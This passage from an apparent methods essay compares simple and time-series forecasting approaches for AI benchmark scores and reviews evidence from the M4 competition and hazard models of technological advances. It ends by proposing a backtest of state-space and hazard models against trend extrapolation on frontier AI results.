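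They evaluated 19 open models on 12 dated sets of questions, and added public results for 28 models on LiveCodeBench, a programming test that regularly adds new problems. Each method forecast one year or one month ahead from earlier scores. The table shows mean absolute errors in percentage points:

| Method | 12 datasets, yearly | 12 datasets, monthly | LiveCodeBench, monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
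| Average of all past scores | 3.08 | 2.16 | 15.5 |
| Straight line | 2.76 | 1.53 | 8.5 |
| Latest score | 2.00 | 1.74 | 8.5 |
| Simple exponential smoothing | 2.09 | 1.37 | 9.1 |
| Damped Holt smoothing | 2.36 | 1.39 | 8.7 |
| ARIMA | 2.27 | 1.43 | 10.3 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.94 | 1.34 | 8.8 |

Forecasting from only the latest score, rather than the average of all past scores, cut the error by about a third in the yearly data and a fifth in the monthly data. In the monthly data, every time-series method had an even lower error. ARIMA models describe how each value depends on earlier values and shocks, and Chronos-2 is a large neural network trained in advance on many time series.

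The two smoothing methods matter most here, and both are effectively simple state-space models. Simple exponential smoothing moves its estimate a fixed share of the way towards each new score, as a Kalman filter does for a drifting level once its gain is constant. Damped Holt smoothing adds a slope that shrinks further into the future, like the damped slope described earlier.

Simple smoothing had a 24% lower error than the straight line in the yearly data and a 10% lower error in the monthly data. Damped Holt's error was 14% and 9% lower, respectively. The straight line was slightly more accurate than both on LiveCodeBench.

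Noise can explain most of this pattern. Several of the datasets have about 10,000 questions a year, so a yearly score has little sampling error and the right gain is close to 1, which means relying almost entirely on the latest score. Monthly scores come from fewer questions, so some averaging over past months helps. By that reasoning, smoothing should also have helped on LiveCodeBench, which has only about 44 problems a month, but it didn't. Thomas and colleagues required a year of history before each forecast, which left at most twelve months to predict on LiveCodeBench, and all 28 models faced the same problems each month.

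These results show that modelling a drifting level can be worthwhile in benchmark data. They probably don't carry over to the frontier, where forecasters mostly need to predict growth. Although the latest score is a strong forecast for a model that stays the same, it is a poor one for a record that rises by 14 points a year.

Thomas and colleagues also found that a more accurate forecast doesn't always lead to a better choice between models. In the monthly data, the latest score had a smaller forecast error than the historical average, but picking the model with the best historical average worked better. Most of the latest score's advantage in accuracy came from errors that all models shared, such as those from a month of hard questions. Removing the shared errors shrank the advantage from 20% to 3%. A method can predict the general level of scores well but their order badly, so anyone forecasting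 which company will lead should test how well it predicts the gaps between companies.

### Simple and complex methods elsewhere

The largest general test of forecasting methods is the M4 competition, which Spyros Makridakis and colleagues ran in 2018. Competitors forecast 100,000 series from business, economics, demography and other fields, and the organizers compared the forecasts with values they had held back. One of the benchmark forecasts was a simple average of three kinds of exponential smoothing. None of the six pure machine-learning entries beat this average, and only one beat a seasonally adjusted no-change forecast.

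A complex method won the M4 forecasting competition, which people often cite as proof that simple methods win. Slawek Smyl, then at Uber, combined exponential smoothing with a neural network and beat the averaged benchmark by nearly 10%. His method kept a separate level for every series and learned the network's settings from many series at once. Of the 17 most accurate methods, 12 were combinations of other methods.

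For AI benchmarks, this suggests averaging a few simple forecasts and using many benchmarks together to estimate the parameters that are hard to estimate from one, such as the variance of the slope. A flexible model fitted to one short series lacks the data that made complex models useful. Farmer and Lafond's results for other technologies support this approach, since a random walk forecast better than the regression line and a single shared parameter gave the most reliable intervals.

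Hazard models have had a stricter test on electronic components. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) tracked 204 product characteristics, such as memory speed, in distributors' catalogues. They defined the frontier as the level reached by the best 1% of products, and an advance as a rise of more than 26% in that level. They used a logistic model to estimate the probability of an advance in the following year, which makes it a discrete-time hazard model. For each test year from 2005 to 2023, they fitted the model only to data from earlier years.

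The basic version used four facts about the frontier's history, including the time since its last advance. A larger version added twenty indicators, such as the number of competing manufacturers and how fast the typical product was improving. The extra indicators made the forecasts worse, raising the Brier score from 0.098 to 0.105. The larger model was also badly overconfident, with advances following only 10.7% of the time when it forecast a 20% to 30% chance.

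Even the basic version was barely informative. There were 262 advances in 2,393 forecasts, a rate of 10.9%, and forecasting that probability every time would have scored 0.0975, slightly better than either model. Nobody could have known the exact rate beforehand, but a running average of past years might have come close. The time since the last advance didn't help once M'Hamdi and Jeong allowed for slow changes in the overall rate. That is a reason for caution about the ECI, where sixteen waits seemed to show the hazard rising in the weeks after a record. But electronic components are a different field from AI, and yearly data can't show what happens within weeks.

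A high score for telling events from non-events can also mislead when the model makes no forecast. The regression of benchmark saturation by Akhtar and colleagues has about a 98% probability of ranking a saturated benchmark above an unsaturated one, but it uses data from a single point in time and forecasts no dates.

### The missing comparison

Searches of the preprint literature also found no study that tests a state-space or hazard model against trend extrapolation on frontier AI scores. The worked examples in earlier sections can't replace such a study, because each is a single forecast on a single series. The straight line predicted Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon more accurately than the Kalman filter did, while the filter's forecast of GPT-5's ECI score was almost exactly right once its data included o1's score.

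A proper test could use the ECI, METR's horizons within a single version of its task suite, and about twenty separate benchmarks on the logit scale. The tester would rebuild each series as it stood at the start of every half-year from 2023 and forecast six months ahead. Six months is short enough to give several windows that don't overlap and long enough for growth to matter. A twelve-month forecast could be a secondary measure.

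These are the methods to compare:

| Question | Baselines | Dynamic methods |
|---|---|---|
| What will the best score be? | No change; a straight line; a line that favours recent scores | Random walk with drift; local linear trend; local linear trend with random jumps |
| Will a new record come within three months? | Constant rate | Discounted rate; hazard that depends on the time since the last record |
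| Will the frontier cross a set threshold within six months? | Date at which the straight line crosses, with its prediction interval | Hazard that depends on the remaining distance; simulated paths from the local linear trend |

All the methods should use the same scores. If the filter uses results for every strong model and the line uses only record scores, a difference in accuracy could come from the data rather than the methods. Each method also needs to produce a full probability distribution. For the no-change forecast, the spread can be based on the size of past six-month gains.

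The main results would be the average difference in log score and each method's RMSE divided by that of the straight line, so that benchmarks with different units count equally. Coverage would show whether the intervals contained the actual scores as often as intended, and Winkler scores would show whether they did so while staying narrow enough to be useful. The tester would estimate the uncertainty of these results by resampling whole half-years, with all their benchmarks, because every benchmark in a given half-year reflects the same few new models.

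By the earlier calculation, such a test provides about as much information as 21 independent forecasts. That is almost enough to detect a 30% reduction in error but far too little to detect a 10% reduction, about the size of the gain from smoothing in the monthly data of Thomas and colleagues. The test would therefore probably show no significant difference even if dynamic models were moderately better.

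Hindsight is a harder problem than sample size. Anyone setting up this test now knows that growth sped up in 2024 and will tend to choose a prior that lets the slope change by about the right amount. One safeguard is to estimate the variances and jump rates from series that ended before the test begins, such as the 254 machine-learning benchmarks that Erdil and Sevilla collected up to November 2021. The other is to publish the code and forecasts now and score them every six months. This removes hindsight altogether, but the first twelve-month results would not be available until late 2027.
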